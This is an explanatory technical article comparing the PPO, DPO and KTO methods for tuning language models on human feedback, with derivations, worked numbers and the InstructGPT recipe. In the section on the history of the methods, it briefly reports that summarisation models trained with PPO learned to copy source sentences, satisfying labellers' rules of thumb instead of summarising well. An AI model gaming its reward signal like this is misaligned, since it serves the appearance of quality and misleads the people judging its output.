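# PPO, DPO and KTO compared: data, networks, feedback, stability and implementation

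## What are PPO, DPO and KTO, and what do they have in common?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), direct preference optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) are methods for training a language model using human or automated judgements of its responses. Developers apply them late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to make it more helpful, more accurate or less likely to produce harmful material.

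The need for PPO, DPO and KTO comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that this objective is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A pretrained model may well continue a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions.

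Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy, in which people write example responses and the model learns to imitate them. This helps a good deal, but good examples are expensive, and imitation doesn't show the model which responses to avoid. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people's judgements of which response is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. PPO, DPO and KTO use judgements of responses to improve the model further after SFT.

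### The shared objective

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response. Before training, developers freeze a copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. They use this *reference model* to measure how much the policy has changed.

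Suppose that one prompt has two responses, A, which people judge good, and B, which they judge bad. Partway through training the two models assign them these log-probabilities:

| | Response A (good) | Response B (bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −20 | −22 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −18 | −23 |
| Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | +2 | −1 |

The log-probabilities are large negative numbers because each is a sum over all the tokens in a response; −20 corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion. Only the log-ratios in the bottom row matter for what follows. Training has moved both responses in the right direction, since A is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model (a log-ratio of +2) and B is about 0.37 times as probable (a log-ratio of −1).

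The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler) is the average log-ratio over the responses that the policy itself writes. A single log-ratio can be negative, as B's is, but the average cannot, and it equals zero only when policy and reference model agree completely. It therefore works as a measure of drift. Rafailov and colleagues write the objective that PPO and DPO share as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

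where x is a prompt, y a response written by the policy π, r(x, y) the reward for that response, and π_ref the reference model. In words: earn as much reward as possible on average, and pay for every step away from the starting model. The number beta sets the price. With beta at 0.1, response A incurs a charge of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and response B receives a small rebate of 0.1. If A earned a reward of 1.0, it would count for 0.8.

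The KL penalty is included because the reward is only an estimate of what people want. Rafailov and colleagues say that a learned reward is accurate only for responses similar to those it was fitted on, and that a policy without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that the optimal policy without the penalty gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives a third reason, specific to its task. People judged only the style of a passage, so the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

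PPO, as developers use it on language models, maximises this objective directly. DPO reaches the same optimum by a different route, provided certain assumptions hold. KTO is less closely related to the objective. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, kept the reference model and the log-ratio but maximised a model of human utility taken from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. Beta in KTO controls how quickly the loss levels off, and *KTO* reports that its practical effect is similar to that of beta in DPO.

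Ethayarajh and colleagues define a broader family of methods, "human-aware losses", in which the value of a response depends on its log-ratio measured against some baseline. They prove that DPO and the standard form of PPO belong to this family, and KTO belongs by construction. The family is wide, though, and belonging to it does not make two methods interchangeable.

### From comparisons to rewards

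The objective needs a reward, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so the reward is based on human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that simple comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

To get from comparisons to scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their scores:

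$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\;=\;\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A 1-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a 2-point gap gives it 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, compared this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. To build a *reward model*, developers train a network to give each response a single score, adjusting it until the gaps between scores predict which responses people chose.

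Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave every prediction unchanged, a property DPO relies on. The model also makes some strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, one number captures everything that matters about a response, only differences in that number count, and judgements are independent of one another and of who made them. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent their choices.

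Both DPO and the usual PPO set-up rely on these assumptions. KTO does not use comparisons, so it does not need Bradley-Terry, but it makes its own assumptions about how people value a response.

### From 2017 to 2024

PPO began as a general reinforcement learning algorithm and was only later used for language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and 49 Atari games, where the reward came from the simulator or the game. They presented PPO as a simple and reliable method that would match the stability of an earlier one, trust region policy optimization, with only a few lines changed in a basic implementation. One variant in the paper also had a KL penalty, but it differs from the one in the shared objective. It measured the distance from the policy's previous version to keep each update small,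 whereas the language-model penalty measures the distance from a fixed reference model.

Learning a reward from human judgements was a separate line of work. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour, asked which they preferred, and fitted a reward function to the answers. They too worked with simulated robots and Atari games.

Ziegler and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained a reward model on human choices among four candidate texts and then trained the policy with PPO. When the model was trained with 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its stylistic continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The summarisation models, trained with 60,000 choices, mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected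 that the labellers were using quick rules of thumb, which the policy had learned to satisfy.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022 and called the result InstructGPT. Their procedure became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has three steps, each with its own data:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that labellers wrote, with about 13,000 prompts.
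2. Training a reward model on labellers' rankings of model responses, with about 33,000 prompts.
3. Training the policy with PPO against that reward model, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, showing that a developer could skip the second and third steps and fit the policy directly to stored comparisons with an ordinary classification loss. They tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In 2024 Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO, which needs only a mark of desirable or undesirable on each response instead of comparisons. They found that it matched or exceeded DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. All of these results come from models that are now several generations old.

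### An optimiser and two loss functions

PPO is an optimiser that changes the policy to increase a reward. The reward can come from a game score, a reward model, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. DPO and KTO are loss functions, formulas that measure how badly the policy fits a stored set of judged responses. They use no separate reward, and in their basic form the policy generates no responses during training. A table of the three therefore nearly always compares a whole pipeline, including the reward model, with two formulas. For instance, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compares DPO and KTO with a two-stage RLHF procedure labelled PPO.

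Researchers can use PPO's loss without the reward model and sampling for which PPO is known. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with a method they called "PPO (offline)", a name they concede was "somewhat imprecise". They trained on stored responses, with a reward of +1 for each preferred response and −1 for each rejected one. The method was sensitive to its settings, but it did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. That tie deserves some caution, because none of the methods improved much on SFT alone in models of up to about 7 billion parameters, leaving only the 12- and 13-billion-parameter models as a real test.

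*Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two methods that add PPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can shift the policy's probabilities, to losses of the DPO and KTO type. In the paper's experiments, training stayed stable mainly because of clipping, and the KL penalty mattered less. Every run fit on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so the result may not hold for large models.

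### The usual table

Roitman's recent book compares eleven methods by number of models, data, compute, stability and best use. The version below uses his entries for PPO, DPO and KTO, splits his data column into inputs and feedback, and adds descriptions from *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) to the complexity row.

| | PPO | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
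| Training inputs | Prompts, with responses generated during training | Stored preference pairs | Stored single responses |
| Networks | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Feedback | Scores from a reward model, itself fitted to rankings | Which of two responses is better | Desirable or undesirable |
| Stability | Low | High | High |
| Implementation complexity | High: reward model plus reinforcement learning, very high compute | Low: simple pipeline, low compute | Low: simple pipeline, low compute |
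| Best use | Maximum quality, complex reasoning | Style and safety, limited compute | Production feedback such as thumbs up or down |

Other surveys broadly agree. Szep and colleagues call PPO resource-intensive and unstable, and DPO and its variants more stable. Raheja and Pochhi sum up PPO as "Flexible, unstable", DPO as "Simple, overfit-prone" and KTO as "Binary feedback". But this agreement is weak evidence, because the surveys draw on many of the same papers, including those in which the inventors of DPO and KTO explained why PPO needed replacing.

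Some of the table's cells describe the pipeline around PPO more than PPO itself. The four networks are the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the *value model*, which predicts the final reward from a partly written response. The 2017 version of PPO used neither the reference model nor the reward model. Raheja and Pochhi's table lists Bradley-Terry as PPO's preference model, but that is a property of the reward model usually used with PPO.

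The "stability" row is the least clear. Roitman rates DPO's stability as high, while Raheja and Pochhi warn that DPO overfits. Both can be right if Roitman means that a training run rarely breaks down, and Raheja and Pochhi mean that a smooth run can still end in a worse model. PPO's low rating also depends on what it is compared with. Schulman and colleagues judged it stable relative to other reinforcement learning algorithms, all of which had to learn from their own trial and error. DPO and KTO, in their basic form, avoid that difficulty by learning from a fixed set of responses.

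## How does PPO train a language model?

To train a language model with PPO, developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses. They then run a loop in which the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Two difficulties explain most of the loop's complexity. The reward model scores a response only once it is complete, which may take hundreds of tokens, and the scores are noisy enough that one large update based on them can ruin the policy.

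### Training the reward model

Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of a language model. They replace the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. This new layer normally takes as input the network's internal representation at the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole prompt and response (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

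Training uses preference pairs. If y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the one they rejected, the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}\;=\;-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the labeller's choice. It is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points lower. Training therefore adjusts the reward model most on the pairs it ranks wrongly.

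For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. At first they shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same response appeared in several pairs. Treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example prevented the overfitting. It also saved computation, since the network processed each response only once. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the researchers shifted the scores to make the labellers' own demonstrations average zero.

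The InstructGPT paper tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people by splitting the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, against 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. But these figures are for ordinary responses, and PPO may lead the policy to write unusual ones, which the reward model may judge less accurately.

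Some tasks need no reward model. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming problems with a reward of 10 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise. The loop works the same way whether the reward comes from a reward model or from tests.

### One training step

Each round of the loop goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample a response to each from the current policy. These responses are the *rollouts*.
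3. Score each finished response with the reward model.
4. Subtract a KL penalty at every token, based on how far the policy's probability for that token differs from the reference model's.
5. Use the *value model* to estimate each token's *advantage*, meaning how much better or worse things turned out than expected.
6. Update the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Update the value model to predict more accurately.
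7. Discard the rollouts and begin again with the new policy.

Ouyang and colleagues used 512 prompts per batch and 256,000 rollouts in total, which comes to 500 rounds. Each prompt came up roughly eight times, and the model generated a new response each time.

Steps 3 and 4 give every token a reward. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write it in this form:

$$r_t\;=\;-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\;+\;\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

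Here π_θ is the policy, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the response tokens before it. Each token's reward includes that token's share of the KL penalty, and only the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score.

Response A from the earlier example had a KL penalty of 0.2, so if the reward model gives it 1.5, its total reward is 1.3. If A has ten tokens that contribute equally to the log-ratio, the first nine each receive −0.02 and the last receives 1.5 − 0.02 = 1.48, which adds up to 1.3. In a real response, the penalty would be spread unevenly across tokens, and tokens that had become less likely would each add a small amount to the reward instead of reducing it.

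*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the expected penalty at each token is never negative, so longer responses tend to have a larger total penalty. This could discourage a model from learning to reason at length.

### The value model and the advantage

The simplest way to use these rewards would be to raise the probability of every token in proportion to its response's total reward. This works on average, but it is very noisy. Suppose response A earns 1.3 and another response to the same prompt earns 0.9. Both totals are positive, so the update would make both responses more likely. The policy would learn to favour A only over many samples, because the updates for A are larger on average.

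It helps to subtract a baseline, the expected reward, from each response's reward. If the expected total for this prompt was 1.1, A did 0.2 better and the other response 0.2 worse, so the update makes A more likely and the other response less likely. Lambert notes that a baseline that depends only on the text so far reduces the variance of the update without changing its average.

PPO's baseline comes from the value model, which has much the same architecture as the reward model but makes a prediction at every token instead of giving one score at the end. Given the prompt and the response so far, written s_t, it predicts V(s_t), the sum of the rewards still to come if the current policy finishes the response. The simplest estimate of the advantage is the sum of the rewards that actually followed minus V(s_t).

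Most implementations use a refinement called *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE). It starts from the surprise at each token:

$$\delta_t\;=\;r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The surprise is the token's own reward plus the prediction after the token, minus the prediction before it. The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training normally sets the discount factor to 1, which means no discounting. If the value model predicts 0.90 before a certain token and 1.32 after it, and the token's KL penalty is 0.02, then the token's own reward is −0.02 and the surprise is −0.02 + 1.32 − 0.90 = +0.40, so the response looks 0.4 better with this token than it did without it.

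The advantage adds up the surprise at this token and all the later ones, with less weight on those further away:

$$\hat{A}_t\;=\;\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

Lambda, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the value model. At 0, only the immediate surprise counts, so the estimate has little noise but includes any error in the value model's next prediction. At 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the full sum of later rewards minus V(s_t). This removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes GAE as a mixture of estimates that look one token ahead, two tokens ahead and so on, with lambda controlling the mix.

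A common choice for language models is 0.95. With this value, the weights shrink quickly over a long response. A surprise 20 tokens later counts for 36%, and one 100 tokens later for 0.6%. In a response of several hundred tokens, the final score therefore affects the early tokens almost entirely through the value model's predictions, so a poor value model gives them a poor training signal.

The value model learns from the same rollouts as the policy, by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed:

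$$\mathcal{L}_V\;=\;\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s_t)-G_t\big)^2,\qquad G_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\cdots+r_T$$

T is the position of the last token. Some implementations replace the target G_t with the GAE advantage plus the old prediction. Many also clip changes to the value model's predictions, as the pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) does.

Recent work suggests that value models trained this way are less informative than the theory implies. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) observes that standard training uses the response's final outcome as the target at every token. If a 500-token solution is correct, all 500 positions get the target "correct", including any where the solution was going badly. The true value still changes along the response, but the value model can learn this only by averaging over many responses. *TPPO* (2026) found that standard value models failed to track these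 changes on reasoning tasks.

Some variants of PPO therefore replace the value model with a simpler baseline, such as the average score of several responses to the same prompt. But *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that methods with a value model learned more from a given number of samples. It favours keeping the value model and improving it by having it generate text before giving its estimate.

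### The clipped objective

With an advantage for every token, PPO can update the policy. It often takes several gradient steps (small adjustments to the network's weights) on each batch, to get more use out of the rollouts. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. PPO keeps track of the difference with a probability ratio for each token:

$$\rho_t\;=\;\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

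The *old policy*, π_old, is the version that wrote the current batch. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from it as the steps accumulate. Multiplying the advantage by the ratio corrects for the mismatch, but maximising that product without any limit rewards ever larger changes. Schulman and colleagues therefore proposed a clipped objective:

$$J\;=\;\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

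The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With the usual epsilon of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Assuming the later surprises cancel out, the token from the earlier example has an advantage of +0.4. If it is 1.3 times as likely after a few gradient steps as it was under the old policy, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.4 = 0.52 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. PPO uses the smaller term, 0.48. Small changes in the ratio don't change this value, so its gradient is zero and the token no longer influences the update.

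Now suppose the advantage is −0.4. The two terms become −0.52 and −0.48, and the smaller is −0.52, the unclipped one. This does depend on the ratio, so the gradient passes and pushes the token's probability down. The table adds the two cases in which the token has become less likely:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 1.3 | 0.52 | **0.48** | None |
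| −0.4 | 1.3 | **−0.52** | −0.48 | Pushes its probability down |
| +0.4 | 0.7 | **0.28** | 0.32 | Pushes its probability up |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.28 | **−0.32** | None |

*Bold marks the smaller term, which PPO uses.*

The cases differ because a 30% increase in probability is in the right direction for a good token, and large enough for one batch, but is a mistake for a bad token. PPO needs to be able to correct such mistakes, which happen easily because all tokens share the same network weights, so an update meant for one token also changes the probabilities of others. If the objective used only the clipped term, the gradient would be zero in both cases and the mistake would remain until the next batch.

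Clipping thus prevents a batch of rollouts from changing the policy much more than those rollouts justify, but it does not set a hard limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the range, which only approximates a true constraint. Updates for other tokens can still move a token's ratio further outside the range.

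Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of limiting updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 without any limit, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.76 and 0.70 with clipping at 0.1 and 0.3. The negative average was largely due to one task, where training without a limit produced a policy far worse than random. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and were trained from scratch. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unlimited updates can be disastrous, but weak evidence about how much clipping matters for a large language model that starts out competent.

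### The clip and the KL penalty

The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they measure its distance from different models. The clip compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so the comparison model changes with every new batch. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, which normally stays fixed throughout training.

If a token starts with a probability of 1% and becomes 10% more likely with each batch, its ratio never goes above 1.1, so the clip never acts. But after 20 batches the token is 6.7 times as likely as under the reference model. The log of that ratio is 1.9, so with beta at 0.1 the token incurs a KL penalty of 0.19 each time it appears. The KL penalty therefore responds to slow drift that never triggers the clip. Only the clip responds to sudden changes within a batch, because PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the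 rewards before the gradient steps begin.

The confusion extends to technical sources. In an appendix, Ivison and colleagues write the clipped ratio with the reference model in the denominator. Taken literally, that formula would permanently stop rewarding a good token once it was 20% more likely than under the SFT model. *Back to Basics* (2024) states that the old policy and the reference model are different. The term "trust region" adds to the confusion. In reinforcement learning it means a limit on the size of one update, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the KL penalty "the trust region of RLHF".

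Some developers also update the reference model during training. Xu and colleagues moved theirs gradually towards the policy, reasoning that a fixed reference could keep the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. With a 34-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of introductory programming problems solved within five attempts from 42.3% to 44.4%. The updated reference still lags well behind the old policy, so the two limits remain distinct.

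In many language-model runs, the clip has no effect. If developers take only one gradient step per batch, the ratio is exactly 1 when they compute the update, so there is nothing to clip. Lambert says that this is common, and that the KL penalty is then the main restraint on the policy. Ivison and colleagues took one step per batch of 64 responses by default, so the clipping range of 0.2 listed in their settings could not have affected those policy updates. According to Lambert, the developers of the Tülu 3 models made four updates per batch for the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one for the version with 405 billion, to keep training stable.

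### The InstructGPT recipe

Ouyang and colleagues did use the clip. They split each batch of 512 rollouts into eight parts and took one gradient step on each, so the ratio could move away from 1 after the first step. They set epsilon to 0.2 and beta to 0.02, a fifth of the beta in the example above.

The InstructGPT paper used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Larger reward models could reach a lower loss, but their training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute. The value model also had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. It had therefore already been trained to score complete responses, but still had to be trained to score unfinished ones.

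The recipe also had an ingredient that descriptions of PPO often leave out. After PPO training, the models did worse than the original GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. To counter this, the researchers mixed in ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

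The first part is the shared objective. The second rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text well, weighted by gamma, which they set to 27.8. (This gamma is not the discount factor, which usually has the same symbol.) They used eight times as many pretraining examples as rollouts. Adding this second part greatly reduced the drops in benchmark performance and made little difference to labellers' preferences. The name InstructGPT refers to this version, not to the models trained with PPO alone.

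Labellers preferred responses from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 85% of the time over those from the original GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarisation, 21% of responses from the InstructGPT models contained made-up information, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Both comparisons measure the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and PPO, so they do not show how much PPO contributed.

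Developers can also repeat the last two stages by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, training a new reward model on them and running PPO again. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of this, but most of their comparisons came from SFT models, so their reward model learned mainly from responses written before PPO changed the policy.

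## How does DPO learn without a reward model?

DPO has the same objective as PPO. PPO approaches the best policy by repeatedly sampling responses and scoring them, whereas DPO uses a mathematical formula that gives the best policy for any reward. Rearranged, the formula gives the reward for which any given policy is best. A developer can therefore replace the reward model's scores with rewards calculated from the policy, and fit the policy to preference pairs with the same loss that trains a reward model.

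### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the shared objective is to maximise the average of the reward minus beta times the log-ratio. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues then define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

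This is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The multiplied probabilities no longer sum to 1, so the formula divides them by their total, Z(x), known as the partition function. In terms of π*, the minimisation becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)-\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

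The formula also shows that a smaller beta lets the best policy differ more from the reference model. Suppose response A earns 0.3 more reward than response B. With beta at 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's is e³, or about 20, times as large under the best policy as under the reference model. With beta at 0.5, it is only about 1.8 times as large.

Researchers knew this solution before DPO, but it was hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses.

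### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logs and rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term, beta times the log-ratio, is the *implicit reward*. It is easy to compute by running the two models on the response. The second term still contains Z(x), but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Since Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, it is the same for both responses and cancels:

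$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This cancellation is why DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt. With a single response, β log Z(x) would remain in the formula, and responses to different prompts would leave two terms that don't cancel, since each prompt has its own Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version of DPO for rankings of several responses to one prompt, in which Z(x) cancels in the same way.

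Dropping Z(x) loses no information about preferences, because the term β log Z(x) adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt. This shift changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward function, exactly one such shift turns it into an implicit reward, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. In principle, a policy's log-ratios can therefore express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can.

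DPO does learn a reward model, but the same network also serves as the policy. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Lambert says in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book, that people often miss this point and assume DPO involves no reward model.

### The loss and its gradient

To train the policy, DPO replaces π* with the current policy π_θ and applies the reward model's loss, with implicit rewards r̂ in place of scores:

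$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Each pair requires four log-probabilities, for two responses under two models.

In the earlier example, good response A had a log-ratio of +2 and bad response B had −1. With beta at 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. That margin corresponds to a 57.4% probability that A is preferred, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

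The gradient of the loss shows how training changes the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\Big[\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}_{\text{push up}}-\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}_{\text{push down}}\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected response's probability. The weight sets the strength of both changes and equals the current probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected response is the better one. For A and B, this is 1 − 0.574 = 0.426. If the labeller had preferred B instead, the margin would be −0.3 and the weight 0.574.

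| Difference in log-ratios | Margin (beta = 0.1) | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

As with a reward model, training therefore concentrates on the wrongly ordered pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could cause the model to degenerate. The weight never reaches zero, however, so widening the margin always lowers the loss a little further.

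### Only the difference counts

Now suppose both log-ratios fall by 5, to −3 for A and −6 for B. The margin is still 0.1 × (−3 − (−6)) = 0.3, so the loss and the weight stay at 0.554 and 0.426. But A, the good response, is now 5% as probable as under the reference model. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, which may be better or worse than A. Lambert notes that DPO tends to lower the probability of both responses in practice.

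DPO has no separate KL penalty. Instead, the reference model constrains training implicitly (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*), and this constraint is weaker than it looks. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that it limits how far the ratio between the two responses' probabilities moves, but not how far each probability moves on its own.

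A positive margin also doesn't mean that the preferred response is more probable, as Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. In the example, the reference model makes A 7.4 times as probable as B. If a labeller prefers B, and training raises B's log-ratio to 1 while A's stays at 0, the margin is positive but A is still 2.7 times as probable as B.

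The shared objective has the same property, because its KL penalty can outweigh a small difference in reward. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with beta at 0.1, the objective's best policy would still favour the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. That figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average reward gap in the paper's data was about 0.02 points. With a gap that small, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time.

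### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF with a reward model. This could mean that both methods reach the same policy from the same comparisons, or that both reach the policy that is truly best by the labellers' standards.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two procedures reach the same policy under three conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same reward functions, both procedures must find their exact optimum, and the policy network must be able to represent the resulting policy. The equivalence holds for any amount or variety of data, because both procedures would make the same mistakes.

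For DPO to reach the truly best policy, more has to be true:

- The Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences correctly.
- The policy network can represent the best policy.
- There are enough comparisons to show how often people prefer each response.
- The comparisons cover the responses that the policy might come to write.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

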